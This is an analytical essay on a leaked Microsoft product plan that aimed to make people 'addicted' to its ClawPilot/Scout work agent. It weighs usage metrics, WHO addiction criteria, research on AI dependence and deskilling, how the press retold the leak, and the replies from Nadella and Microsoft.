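People request a tool before they have used it, so the many requests for ClawPilot reflect curiosity or hope. The lack of marketing is better evidence, because it suggests that employees chose the app instead of following an order. But Shahine had promoted it on LinkedIn and his blog. In Microsoft's history of the project, he recalls receiving hundreds and perhaps thousands of messages after his new job became public, from people who wanted to help, learn or show him their own work.

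The claim closest to dependence is Shahine's line about daily use and high retention. It is unclear whether he wrote it in the plan, in the second internal document or in a public post. Koebler and Maiberg credit the sentences around it to the plan, but this one to Shahine by name. IBTimes UK, relying on their report, also credits Shahine. An internal document is somewhat more likely, because Koebler and Maiberg name his blog when they draw on it elsewhere in the article. In any case, Shahine was describing the success of a product he headed, and the quotation contains no retention rate, period or number of users.

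The app's growth also limits what "high retention" could have meant. GeekWire reported 100 daily users one week and more than 3,000 the next, so at least 2,900 of the later group were not daily users a week earlier. If Shahine wrote the line around 1 May, he could have tracked only about 3% of the later group for longer than a week. By the June launch he would have had about a month of data on most of them.

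Notebookcheck nonetheless treats the line as proof that the addiction strategy works, and adds that the software had a very low bounce rate. Nothing quoted from Shahine or the plan gives a bounce rate, which is usually the share of visitors who leave a website after seeing one page.

### What retention and intensity measure

Suppose 200 employees at a company install an assistant. Four weeks later, 160 of them still use it every working day, so its four-week retention is 80%. They make 3,200 requests a day, and the average of 20 per person is a simple measure of intensity.

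The average could be misleading. If ten enthusiasts made 200 requests each, they would account for 2,000 of the total, and the other 150 users would need to average only eight each to make up the rest.

Even a separate log for every employee would not show why they used the assistant. The three invented workers below have identical records.

| | Useful tool | Habit | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
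| Reason for opening it | It finishes a report quickly | Sitting down at the desk prompts it | The worker feels restless until they have checked it |
| The assistant is down for a day | The worker writes the report by hand and loses an hour | The worker opens it twice by reflex, then carries on | The worker keeps trying to reconnect and neglects other work |
| The worker decides to use it less | They use it less | They forget a few times, then change their routine | They try repeatedly and fail |
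| Effect on the rest of life | Free time | Very little | Lost sleep and missed deadlines, but the use continues |
| Record after four weeks | 20 working days, 400 requests | 20 working days, 400 requests | 20 working days, 400 requests |

The worker with the useful tool may also depend on it, if writing the report by hand takes so long that they would miss their deadlines. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to interview the users or see what they did without the software. An October 2026 post on Microsoft's Copilot blog similarly advises builders of agents that deciding how to improve an agent "takes more than a count of active users", because the builder needs to know what people find useful.

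Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) also presents such counts as good news. It reports that Copilot conversations per user nearly doubled in a year and calls this a "deepening" of use. A critic could call the same increase growing dependence, and the number alone isn't enough to favor either reading.

### Why Microsoft's volunteers are weak evidence about other workers

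The 200 people in the example chose to install the assistant. If the company employs 10,000 people and gives the assistant to everyone, the other 9,800 may find it less appealing. If only a quarter of them still use it after four weeks, retention across the company would be about 26%, even though the volunteers' 80% was accurate.

ClawPilot's early users were volunteers of this kind, and they also worked for the company that made it. Some could rewrite the parts they disliked and submit the code. Many presumably had professional reasons to learn about agents, at an employer that had, in Koebler and Maiberg's words, "reoriented almost everything it does to focus on AI". An accountant at another company who has never heard of OpenClaw has none of these reasons to stick with ClawPilot.

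Use of an AI product may also mean something different inside the company that sells it. *New employee Copilot usage* (Vorvoreanu, Graham and colleagues, 2025) followed 125 Microsoft interns through surveys, interviews and diaries. The more frequent Copilot users felt better socialised at work. The study reports only an association, so Copilot may have helped them settle in, or interns who had already settled in may have been readier to use the company's own assistant. Either way, frequent use at Microsoft can go along with a sense of belonging, which a law firm testing Scout might not see.

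Landymore remarks that Microsoft's own employees would be the first to get hooked. But the pilot is a poor guide to how customers would behave, and it probably overstates how many would keep using Scout.

### The World Health Organization's criteria

No official diagnosis covers excessive use of AI. The closest established model is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization (WHO) defines in the 11th revision of its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three features: impaired control over gaming, increasing priority given to gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued or escalating gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair the person's functioning, for example at work or in the family, and would normally have been evident for at least 12 months.

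Failed attempts to cut down would be a sign of impaired control, but none of the reports mentions one. An anonymous Microsoft employee told 404 Media that "more and more addiction" was happening with AI chatbots and agents, but the employee was describing a general trend, not a colleague who could not stop using ClawPilot. Impaired control is also harder to judge when work is scheduled, because an automation can run every Monday without the user starting it each time.

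Growing priority is a change within one person's life, so a growing number of users is not evidence of it. Employers set many of the priorities at work, and someone who spends all morning on email may have a job that requires it. Better evidence would be an employee who kept adjusting an agent's instructions through dinner, or who neglected their job to do so. Members of Shahine's team used their prototypes all day, but testing them was their job. Microsoft told Android Authority that its goal was "more time back", which would be the opposite of growing priority, but the company offered no measurement to support it.

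The criterion of continued use despite harm concerns people who carry on while the behaviour damages their health, work or relationships, and the quoted documents describe nobody in that position. The nearest example on record is the run-on email that Shahine's own agent sent, after which he kept using the agent. People often keep a tool that makes occasional mistakes because it helps them more than it hurts them. OpenClaw's security risks are serious, but a user who takes these risks unknowingly, or because an employer has approved the software, is not showing a symptom of addiction.

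The time requirement alone would make a diagnosis premature. Microsoft began the pilot in March, so no employee outside the development team had used ClawPilot for much more than three months when Scout launched. OpenClaw had been public for only about seven months. WHO's word "normally" allows exceptions, but an exception would need strong evidence of the other features.

The reported use meets none of the criteria. Nobody appears to have asked the employees about problems, so some may have had them. But WHO notes that gaming disorder affects only a small proportion of people who play, even though many games are built to hold attention. Daily use of an assistant that files expenses would be a much weaker reason to suspect a disorder than playing those games.

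### The dispute over "AI addiction"

Researchers disagree about whether AI addiction is a distinct condition. Those who think it is acknowledge that it is not in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, but see a familiar pattern of addiction in a new setting. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* describes compulsive use, reduced control, psychological withdrawal and impaired functioning. Older forms of internet addiction often centred on one activity, such as gaming. The paper argues that AI is different because its responses are personal, adaptive and humanlike.

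*Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* adds constant availability to the features that could increase the risk. It cites a study of young adults in Bogotá, for whom using generative AI was a stronger reward than money under certain conditions. That is compatible with addiction, but people also give up small sums for things that are merely useful or interesting. Among Danish high-school students, those who had friend-like conversations with chatbots reported more loneliness and less social support than non-users, though they may have sought out the chatbots because they were already lonely.

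Supporters can also point out that WHO recognised gaming disorder only after treatment programmes for people with such problems had appeared in many parts of the world. The lack of an AI-related diagnosis in 2026 therefore does not show that nobody needs help.

The sceptics object to both the concept and the measurements. *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically* criticises terms such as "ChatGPT addiction". It starts from the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, found in phone assistants, shopping recommendations, social media and robots. A single label for problems with all of these would hide what the person is doing. Although both use AI, someone who cannot stop talking to a companion chatbot may need quite different help from someone who cannot stop watching recommended videos.

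Montag and Becker (2026) argue in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* against looking for a single cause, because mental disorders arise from a complicated interaction of genes and environment. A product would therefore be at most one factor among several. If that is correct, a development team could make an app more tempting, but it could not simply decide to make a whole workforce addicted.

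Vasiliu (2026) takes a middle position in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviewing the evidence without proposing an established diagnosis. Based on preliminary data, Vasiliu suggests that emotional attachment, instant reinforcement and a one-sided sense of relationship may contribute to compulsive use in vulnerable people.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies by Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed criticism of the measurements. Almost all the studies relied on surveys, mostly taken at a single point in time. More than half used college or university students, and samples ranged from 34 to 3,843 people. The researchers also disagreed on terms. One 2025 paper in the review treats AI dependency as "a specific form of behavioral addiction", while another from the same year says dependence "generally does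 not reach the severity associated with addiction".

The studies' questionnaires often failed to match their definitions. Dagnino and colleagues found that 16 studies framed the problem as addiction or compulsive use, but that only seven of them had questions that mainly measured it. One questionnaire included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" alongside "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". A satisfied user with no impairment could agree with the last of these. Another study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

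A worker who always used Scout to arrange meetings because it did this well could score highly on a badly designed addiction scale. Most of the scales copied their criteria from frameworks for behavioural addiction. Dagnino and colleagues object that this assumes, without testing, that problematic AI use resembles gambling or gaming.

Four studies with behavioural measures found that people who scored higher for AI addiction tended to score higher for depression, but could not establish which came first. On balance, the evidence supports taking compulsive AI use seriously as a problem for some people, but it does not yet support a separate diagnosis. It offers even less support for calling ClawPilot's daily users addicted. Dagnino and colleagues searched for studies in July 2025, four months before OpenClaw's release, so none of the 37 studies could have included an agent built on it.

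### What happens when people lose AI help

Dependence is easier to test than addiction, because researchers can take the tool away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports doing so in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a sidebar assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers, so skipping is a fairly direct sign of giving up.

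The second experiment repeated the test with a better comparison, and the third used reading questions. The table compares average results after the assistant was removed with those of a control group that never had it.

| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved, after AI help | Problems solved, control | Problems skipped, after AI help | Problems skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
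| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with AI could do that without understanding fractions, and the rule left 185 AI users and only 120 controls. A short pretest without AI corrected this in the second experiment, where the gap shrank to six points and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

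How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people with access chose how to use the assistant, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result.

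Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Working without help then feels harder, so people become more likely to hand over the next task, and the cycle repeats. If this is right, dependence could deepen without any craving for the tool. But the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and the researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or grows over months of daily use.

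*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a similar result in school mathematics, from a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised the students' performance during practice by 48%, but they did 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed as a tutor partly reduced the harm.

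*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (October 2026) found a milder pattern. AI help improved people's results in a game while they had it, but gave them no reliable advantage in later games without it. Among 97 participants, those who did better with help tended to do worse alone (a correlation of about -0.31). Players who had received help also rated their success in the unassisted round more highly than the comparison group did. People who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their turns with the AI did benefit, holding 1.78 more discs per unassisted game than people who had never had its help.

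These experiments measured how much worse people did without a tool, which is closer to dependence, and none of them measured addiction. A person who gives up on a fraction problem after losing a calculator-like assistant may not want the assistant back.

### Which findings apply to a work agent

The findings on lost practice apply most directly to Scout. A chatbot user can ask for a hint, but someone who delegates an expense claim to an agent wants a finished claim. In that respect, Scout's users resemble the participants who asked for answers, the group that did worst afterwards.

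This could make Scout harder to give up, in addition to the difficulty of switching to a rival. Suppose the invented sales manager described earlier got out of practice, so that her eight hours of weekly chores would take nine by hand. Losing Scout would then add 6.5 hours to her week instead of 5.5. The extra hour would come from her being out of practice, not from any improvement in Scout.

How much the loss matters depends on the task. Fractions are a foundation for later mathematics. Few people need to get better at itemising hotel bills, and forgetting how may not matter if they never have to do it again. Sorting an inbox and preparing a meeting require more judgement, and workers learn from them who is unhappy, which project is late and what a manager cares about. A new employee who delegated these jobs from the start might never learn to do them well.

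There is less direct evidence from workplaces. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, in which knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. They also cite an observational study of a possible loss of skill among endoscopists who had worked with AI. Both studies concern people doing their jobs, which makes them more relevant to Scout than a fractions test. But Liu and colleagues class this earlier evidence as largely correlational, so it cannot establish that AI caused the changes. Answering the question would require following office workers before, during and after months with an agent like Scout, which none of these studies did.

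The findings on companionship apply much less well to Scout. Dagnino and colleagues associate emotional dependence with loneliness, anxious attachment and a perception of the AI as warm and emotionally intelligent. Some of the studies they reviewed concerned Replika, a chatbot that people use for company. Scout is advertised as a tool to move meetings and follow up on decisions, and a user can value that without feeling anything for the software.

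Dagnino and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who adopt AI for practical reasons may gradually become emotionally involved without noticing. A work agent also has some of the features that encourage people to treat software as a person, such as its own account and a memory of past conversations. Shahine told GeekWire that his ClawPilot assistant goes by "Sebastien", after the crab in *The Little Mermaid*. Giving an assistant a joke name is far from emotional dependence, and none of the reports describes an employee who was emotionally attached to ClawPilot.

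## How news reports described the documents

Nearly every article about the plan used the same few quotations, which 404 Media had published first. Writers differed in how many they included and what they added. Whether they included the three sentences under the heading "Make people addicted" mattered most, because those sentences point to daily dependence, while the heading alone suggests something closer to drugs or gambling.

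### 404 Media's framing

Koebler and Maiberg quoted the passage in full. Their headline attributes the aim to Microsoft, but further down they write that addicting users is the explicit goal of "the people developing the product". The second attribution fits the evidence better, since the plan lists two authors and nobody has reported that their superiors approved it.

404 Media's later pieces used the broader version. The notes to its podcast episode *Google Employees Meme About How Bad Their AI Is* describe Microsoft as "explicitly" wanting to addict people, and its follow-up article refers to what "the company wanted". This wording has some merit because Shahine was a corporate vice president in charge of the product, and a company's aims are set by the people who run it. But someone who saw only the headline would probably mistake one team's plan for company policy.

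### Four early retellings

Landymore, writing for Futurism the next day, also quoted the whole passage and called the wording an "alarming admission". AI companies had long denied making their models engaging enough to harm people's mental health. Landymore explained that users can become unhealthily attached to chatbots because chatbots talk in ordinary language and tend to flatter, and that the question is whether companies knowingly encourage this.

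An internal document about addicting users is relevant to what a company knows. But the harm Landymore describes comes from conversation, and nothing quoted from the plan concerns mental health or emotional attachment. The article also leaves out the plan's list of ClawPilot's duties, such as managing calendars and filing expenses, so a reader could easily picture a companion chatbot.

Landymore's article ends by charging that Microsoft outright claims addiction "is its endgame". In the plan, however, addiction is the heading of the first phase, and in the summary line, the project ends as an "agentic platform". Landymore is more careful earlier in the article, writing "if" Microsoft's goal is to make its AI addictive.

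IBTimes UK quoted more of the documents than Futurism did, including the description of the app and part of the second document. It also used stronger language, describing a "highly calculated blueprint" to make the software a "habit-forming utility" for millions of people. Both phrases are IBTimes UK's own. "Calculated" is an odd description of a passage that credits organic growth and sets no target or date. The only user count quoted from the plan is "more than 1,000", so the millions are a guess at Microsoft's ambitions, though a fair one for a product connected to Microsoft 365. One subheading calls the intended users "unsuspecting". The plan says that they have never heard of OpenClaw, but people often don't know who made the components of the products they use.

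Android Authority put "literally" in its headline, but its article is more measured than Futurism's or IBTimes UK's. It set the wording in the context of ordinary engagement targets, explaining that many social media and AI companies track how long people use their services and add features to keep them there longer. It added that most big technology companies do not explicitly say they want to addict people, "at least not publicly". The qualification matters because Microsoft had not said so publicly either, and few outsiders have seen its competitors' planning documents.

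The comparison is partly right. Time spent is a poor measure for an agent that works unattended, but Shahine reported daily use, retention and intensity, which are similar measures. Android Authority also mentioned research in *The Lancet Psychiatry* on chatbots fuelling delusions among vulnerable people, and noted that Scout is an agent, not a general chatbot. It said the wording might still make readers "think twice" about Microsoft's other AI products. That is a reasonable worry about the company's attitude, although the plan covers only ClawPilot. The article's main weakness is that it quotes the headings but omits the passage beneath them, so readers saw the word "addicted" without the phrase that best explains it.

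The Miami Herald's article, which came from the financial site TheStreet, has the same gap. It acknowledges that every maker of business software wants customers to adopt its products and benefits when they find it hard to leave. But it treats the team's framing of the goal as unusual, and infers from it "dependency engineering as a first-order design priority". It describes the strategy as building the habit first and adding the capabilities later, and attributes this to 404 Media. Koebler and Maiberg did write that new features would come later. But the omitted passage says the team would build skills and tools during phase one, so some of the capabilities were meant to arrive with the habit and to cause it.

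### The two employees

404 Media quoted two anonymous Microsoft employees. The first, whom it described as familiar with ClawPilot, found the addiction language "very troubling". This employee said addiction was "something no product should be making a part of its build strategy" and that the document was "saying the quiet part out loud". The second asked whether all major technology companies didn't ultimately want their software to be addictive, and joked that, luckily, Microsoft was "pretty bad at making addicting products" compared with some of its rivals.

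Both employees seem to assume that the aim existed before anyone wrote it down. The first employee's phrase, "the quiet part," refers to something people believe but normally keep to themselves. One employee objected to the aim, and the other was indifferent. In the remarks 404 Media published, neither claimed to know what Shahine and Werner had meant by the word.

Their reactions show that at least one person inside Microsoft found the wording disturbing, so not everyone there took it as a harmless idiom. The reactions don't show how common either view was. A reporter could have found an objector without much trouble even if only one employee in 20 objected, especially since people who are upset have more reason to talk to the press.

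More employees may have objected. Rude Vulture, retelling remarks by Koebler, reports that several employees with friends or relatives who had struggled with dependency found the wording offensive. It also reports that others were unsettled that the stated goal was not simply to make a product people found useful. If this is accurate, some staff took the word in its clinical sense. However, the article is unreliable about the plan itself, and 404 Media's published report includes only the two objectors.

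Later writers often overstated how many employees had objected or how strongly. IBTimes UK used the subheading "Internal Staff Sound The Alarm", though only one of the two employees had done so. It also described that person as "close to the project", but the original description, "familiar with ClawPilot", could fit any of the thousand or more people who had the app. Kotaku wrote of employees' "dismay and horror", though one of the two had made a joke about Microsoft's incompetence. A blog post by the certification company AI CERTs said that internal sources had told 404 Media that "several designers" had flagged the wording as unacceptable, but neither employee mentions designers in the remarks that Koebler and Maiberg quote.

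The News International's *Leaked Microsoft documents reveal plan to make AI users ‘addicted’* (2026) merged the two employees' comments into one opinion. According to its opening paragraph, employees say the plan is a rare case of a company stating openly what most of the industry quietly pursues. The first employee commented on the openness and the second on the rest of the industry, but neither called it rare. The article quotes them separately further down. Landymore more accurately described the employees as "mixed on the language".

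### How claims grew in retelling

In the plan, the sentence "This is already happening organically" comes directly after the words about people depending on the app daily. Landes, in *Microsoft's Leaked Plan to "Make People Addicted" to AI Assistant*, presents it as an admission that addiction is already happening among employees. That reading is possible, but it requires "this" to refer to the heading rather than to the sentences in between.

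Other reports treated the same sentence, together with Shahine's line about daily use, as a test result. Kotaku wrote, much as Notebookcheck had, that the approach had "already proven successful" on Microsoft's staff. In the advertising trade press, MediaPost's *Addiction Could Become Microsoft's Hidden Ad Metric* describes early results "leading to continued addiction". The quoted documents contain no such result. They show that people were using the app often, as people would also be expected to use a good calendar.

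Notebookcheck claimed more broadly that addiction was the "primary goal" and that functionality was subordinate in phase one. The claim about functionality overlooks the skills and tools that the team was to build in that phase. The claim about the primary goal has more support, since the phase's heading refers to addiction, but the first phase of a plan is not necessarily its most important. Notebookcheck also changed how the plan was supposed to work. It said the user experience would addict people, which would bring in more users. The plan lists testing the user experience and growing the user base as separate tasks, and attributes dependence to the skills and tools. Notebookcheck quotes the heading but not the passage, so its readers could not notice the difference.

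Several writers moved from describing what the team wanted to describing how it had designed the product. The headline of The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan* refers to a plan to make the agent "deliberately addictive". The workplace trade site Reworked wrote that Microsoft appears to treat dependency as a "design objective". Reworked's version is the closest of these to the text, because it hedges and refers to dependency, and the plan does tell the team to build something that makes people depend on the app. Landes went much further, warning of a "productivity suite" that is "explicitly designed to create workplace addiction". But the first phase concerned one standalone app, and none of the quoted text describes a feature chosen for its addictive effect.

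The claim about design also appears in an online monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The entry, *Microsoft's AI Assistant 'Scout' Designed to Foster User Addiction, Raising Harm Concerns*, states that Microsoft "intentionally designed" Scout to addict users by integrating it deeply into Microsoft 365 and their daily workflows. "Intentionally" has some basis, because the documents' authors wrote the aim down and said they checked it. But the quoted passage sets an aim for an app that already existed and does not describe how it was designed. The entry also gets the method wrong, since phase one relied on the standalone app. It lists consumers as the affected group, although Microsoft made Scout for office workers.

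According to labels on the page, an AI system generated both the entry's summary and the reasoning behind its classification. The page also carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD. The classification is sensible and more careful than the title. The entry lists the case as a "hazard", meaning that harm is plausible, rather than an "incident", because the coverage contained no evidence that harm had occurred. The entry summarises news articles that rely on 404 Media, so it does not independently confirm 404 Media's report.

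Windows Central's *Satya Nadella denies claims Microsoft wants to “make people addicted" to AI* (2026) referred to "alleged plans" and concluded that it was impossible to tell what was true or false in the story. This is too sceptical about the wording, since 404 Media had quoted the plan at length and named its authors. Doubt is warranted about what the authors meant and whether anyone senior had agreed to it.

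Some of the coverage also contains factual errors. The Miami Herald reported that access to Scout's private preview would begin in the fourth quarter of 2026. But in June, InfoQ (2026) was already explaining how organisations could enable the agent, and TechSpot described it as available through the Frontier programme. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so the Miami Herald may have mistaken a financial quarter for a calendar quarter, though nothing in the article indicates this. The errors in the table do not affect what the plan meant, but they are a good reason to check any retelling against 404 Media's quotations.

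| Outlet | Claim | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Kotaku and the Miami Herald | 404 Media published the plan itself | It published quotations and a description |
| IBTimes UK | The plan "surfaced online" | No full copy is public |
| The News International | Scout is a consumer-facing product | Scout is for office work, and InfoQ reports that users need a business licence for GitHub Copilot |
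| Notebookcheck | Scout's design ties users to Windows | The plan describes an app for Apple computers as well |
| Landes | The leak came days after the launch | Both came on 2 June |
| MediaPost | The Information reported the plan first | 404 Media did, two days before The Information reported Nadella's message |

### Advertising, subscriptions and Battelle's argument

Battelle thought the story stood out because Microsoft was an unlikely subject. The company has the smallest advertising business of the big technology firms and, in Battelle's view, the least success at making addictive consumer apps. Battelle sees talk of addiction spreading across the AI industry and expects it to grow as OpenAI builds an advertising platform largely modelled on Instagram's.

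The argument explains why Microsoft has little need for people to stare at Scout, but it doesn't show that the company has little to gain from their dependence on it. According to the Miami Herald's article, only about 3% of Microsoft 365 customers had adopted Copilot at the start of 2026, and the product has since grown to 20 million paid users. At the list price of $30 a month, those users would bring in $7.2 billion a year, though large customers presumably negotiate discounts. Most potential buyers had still not signed up, and existing customers could cancel.

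A hypothetical company that pays $30 a month for each of 1,000 employees spends $360,000 a year. If 700 of them ignore the assistant, the company can drop their licences, which would cost Microsoft $252,000 a year. If all 1,000 rely on it, the company will almost certainly renew. The fee is the same whether each employee uses the assistant for five minutes or five hours a day, but longer use raises Microsoft's computing costs. The maker of an app funded by advertising would much prefer the five hours.

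Business software is also different because employers pay for it. An employer has good reason to object if staff use an assistant compulsively, because that wastes working time. It has less reason to object if they depend on a tool that works, at least until the price goes up. Kotaku points to sudden increases in what programmers pay for AI coding tools such as Claude and Copilot. These increases show that a supplier can charge more once people rely on a product, but not that Microsoft planned to do so with Scout. The Miami Herald predicts that people who buy software for companies will consider the leak in their evaluations.

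Microsoft charges by usage for its later Autopilot agent. This changes the incentive again, because the company earns more if it encourages people to delegate even jobs that hardly need doing. An employer might notice the higher bill before any employee felt there was a problem.

*Microsoft wants users to be addicted to Scout, their AI personal assistant* (2026), a post on the personal blog disassociated, treats the leak as no surprise at all. It argues that Microsoft has long built dependency more than addiction, citing the "numerous lock-ins and lock-outs" that made Windows steadily harder to leave. The post does not name any of these lock-ins or lock-outs, but its general point weakens Battelle's. If "addicted" meant dependent, the aim suited Microsoft's business quite well, and only the choice of word was unusual for the company.

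MediaPost also questions how separate Scout is from advertising. Advertisers have traditionally wanted clicks and screen time, but MediaPost suggests that if people begin to find and buy products through agents, their attachment to a particular agent could become valuable to brands too. Travel booking is one way this could happen. TechSpot reports that Microsoft employees already use Scout to book travel, and an agent that books a hotel has to choose one. But MediaPost offers no evidence that Microsoft intends to let brands pay to influence that choice, and a company paying for both the agent and the room would have good reason to complain if it did.

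## What Microsoft and its chief executive replied

Before publishing its story, 404 Media told Microsoft that it was writing about the words "make people addicted" in the heading and asked for comment and context. According to 404 Media, Microsoft ignored the question and sent only a link to its announcement of Scout.

The announcement Microsoft sent in reply did not answer the question. In it, Microsoft explains what Scout does and how companies can restrict it, and says that employees tried an early version so that the company could learn "how always-on agents show up in real work". Microsoft does not say how the team hoped to win users. Shahine wrote both the announcement and the document Microsoft had been asked about.

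### Nadella's message to staff

Nadella wrote to staff about the report on Thursday 4 June, two days after it came out. The technology news site The Information obtained his message, and 404 Media reprinted a long passage from it. Nadella wrote that addicting users "is absolutely a non goal!" He added that "if anything we are doing the exact opposite", since Microsoft wanted AI to empower people and add "real value to human endeavor and broad economic growth". He told the recipients that teams should be clear about this. He also wrote that he did not know what the document was or who was "writing and leaking this nonsense", and suggested that the people responsible "may want to go work elsewhere".

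Accounts differ on who received Nadella's message. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that he wrote to about 50 top engineers, while 404 Media refers only to staff. The figure of 50 has the better source, because The Decoder credits it to the outlet that obtained the message. MediaPost mentions a message board, but apparently as the place where someone had viewed the leaked plan, not where Nadella posted his reply. The engineers may also have shared a message board, so both details could be right.

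Nadella's message went to 50 senior people and was not a company-wide policy, which limits how much it could change. He seems to have relied on the recipients to pass it on. None of the reports describes any further instruction to Shahine's team.

Nadella's message became public only because somebody passed it to The Information, though Battelle praises him for making a "very public point" of chastising his own staff. Kotaku suspects the leak was convenient for Microsoft and treats the message as damage control. That is possible, but the article offers no evidence, and any of the 50 or so recipients could have passed the message on without the company's approval.

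### The company's statement

Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, also gave The Information a statement. Android Authority received a longer version and added it to its article early on 5 June, New York time. Microsoft had answered two other outlets within three days of 404 Media's report, but 404 Media writes that the company "said nothing to us".

In the version of its statement that Android Authority printed, Microsoft said Scout was for "helping people accomplish tasks more effectively — not encouraging dependency". It added, "Our goal isn't more screen time. It's more time back." Microsoft also referred to its Responsible AI principles, its published commitments on how it builds AI, and promised a "thoughtful approach to the rollout" in which people would have "clear choice and control in how they engage".

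The Decoder paraphrases Shaw as saying that Scout should ultimately lead to less screen time, which goes slightly further than Microsoft's own wording. Microsoft would still meet its stated goal if a worker saved an hour with Scout and spent it on another screen.

Android Authority found the statement hard to reconcile with an internal call to addict people, even if the product reduces their screen time. The conflict over dependence is clearer, because the plan's first phase called for skills and tools that make people "depend on it daily", while Microsoft said three days after the leak that it was not encouraging dependency. It did not explain the discrepancy. The company may have changed the team's aim or never approved it, or Shaw may have meant only unhealthy dependence.

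### 404 Media's rejoinder

404 Media responded to Nadella that its first article had named the authors, Shahine and Werner. Shahine's title was "Corporate Vice President of Microsoft Scout", and he had announced the product on Microsoft's official blog. The site concluded that Nadella either could not read or did not know what was happening with some of his company's most prominent products.

Nadella may not have known who wrote the plan. His message linked to Futurism's retelling of Koebler and Maiberg's report in 404 Media, so he may never have seen the original. There, the plan's writers are named after the opening paragraphs, and readers have to sign up to get that far. Still, a chief executive could easily have found out who they were before suggesting that they leave.

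404 Media also accused Microsoft of attacking its report internally and to another outlet. The accusation is partly fair, since Nadella's message would have led many readers to doubt the story. But neither Nadella nor Shaw disputed any of the quotations. "Nonsense" seems to refer to the document or the idea in it, since Nadella was complaining about whoever wrote and leaked the document.

### What the replies deny

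Nadella denied that addiction was a goal and said he did not know what the document was, but he did not call it a forgery. His remark about working elsewhere suggests he assumed that a Microsoft employee had written it. His reply does not confirm that the plan is genuine, but it gives no reason to doubt it.

| Question | Nadella's message | Company statement |
|---|---|---|
| Is addiction a goal? | No, "absolutely a non goal" | The word does not appear |
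| Is dependence a goal? | No direct answer | Microsoft is "not encouraging dependency" |
| Is the plan genuine? | Nadella is "not sure what this document is" | No answer |
| Did Shahine and Werner write it? | No names | No names |
| Had anyone senior approved it? | No answer | No answer |

Both of Nadella's claims could be true even if the plan is genuine. The plan lists him among the employees who had ClawPilot, and Runtime's *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad* quotes him describing Autopilots in his speech at Build. He therefore knew about the product, but he could have used and promoted it without reading its team's planning documents.

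Nadella's denial is also better evidence of Microsoft's position from 4 June onwards than of the team's aims earlier that spring. A chief executive can decide that addiction is not a goal, but that doesn't change what two employees had already written. Kotaku responded to his phrase "the exact opposite" by asking sarcastically whether Microsoft hoped people would hate Scout and never use it again. Nadella presumably meant that AI should leave people more capable, but he gave no example of how Scout did so.

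Nine days after Nadella's message to staff, Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft CEO admits AI tokenmaxxing is "addictive"*, quoted him as saying, "I'm a tokenmaxxer too, it's addictive." Tokenmaxxing is slang for using AI models as heavily as possible. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and customers often pay by the token. Nadella was urging employees to waste fewer tokens. His remark gives some support to the view that "addictive" was casual office language at Microsoft, though joking about one's own enthusiasm is different from planning to make other people addicted.

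The plan could matter more if Scout ever caused serious harm, according to Zbyněk Sopuch, chief technology officer of the data security firm Safetica. He told the workplace trade site Reworked that the document would become an exhibit in any regulatory inquiry (Barry, 2026, *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus.'*). Microsoft would presumably cite Nadella's message in its defence. Investigators could then ask for what neither reply provided, such as earlier drafts and a list of the people who received the plan.

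### Whether "more time back" rules out dependence

People could spend less time on screens and still depend on Scout, because an agent can do the most for people who rarely look at it. Laura Stash, an executive at the technology company iTech, told Barry that people first take always-on agents for granted and then forget about them, while organisations adapt around them without fully understanding what they do. Stash concedes that this brings productivity and speed, but fears that companies may lose judgement and knowledge. On this view, saving people time could itself contribute to their dependence on Scout.

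Microsoft could test its claim about time fairly easily. It could measure how long a group of workers spent on email and scheduling before they had Scout and three months later, then compare the change with that of a similar group without it. Microsoft has published no such results for Scout.

In a set of answers about responsible use, Microsoft says it evaluates Scout in four areas: task completion, the quality of responses, users' ratings, and safety and compliance. It does not list time savings or dependence. An agent could do well in all four areas while saving its users little time or leaving them unable to manage without it. Microsoft may collect other data privately, but its published measures do not support the claim that Scout gives people "more time back".

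The same answers address one kind of over-reliance, which is trusting the agent when it is wrong. Microsoft tells users to treat documents and messages as drafts, and warns against using Scout for legal filings or medical decisions without human review. A worker who follows this advice could still forget how to do the job without Scout.

### How much control the worker has

The promise of "clear choice and control" is easier to check, because Microsoft published detailed instructions for the preview. They describe considerable control, most of it held by the employer.

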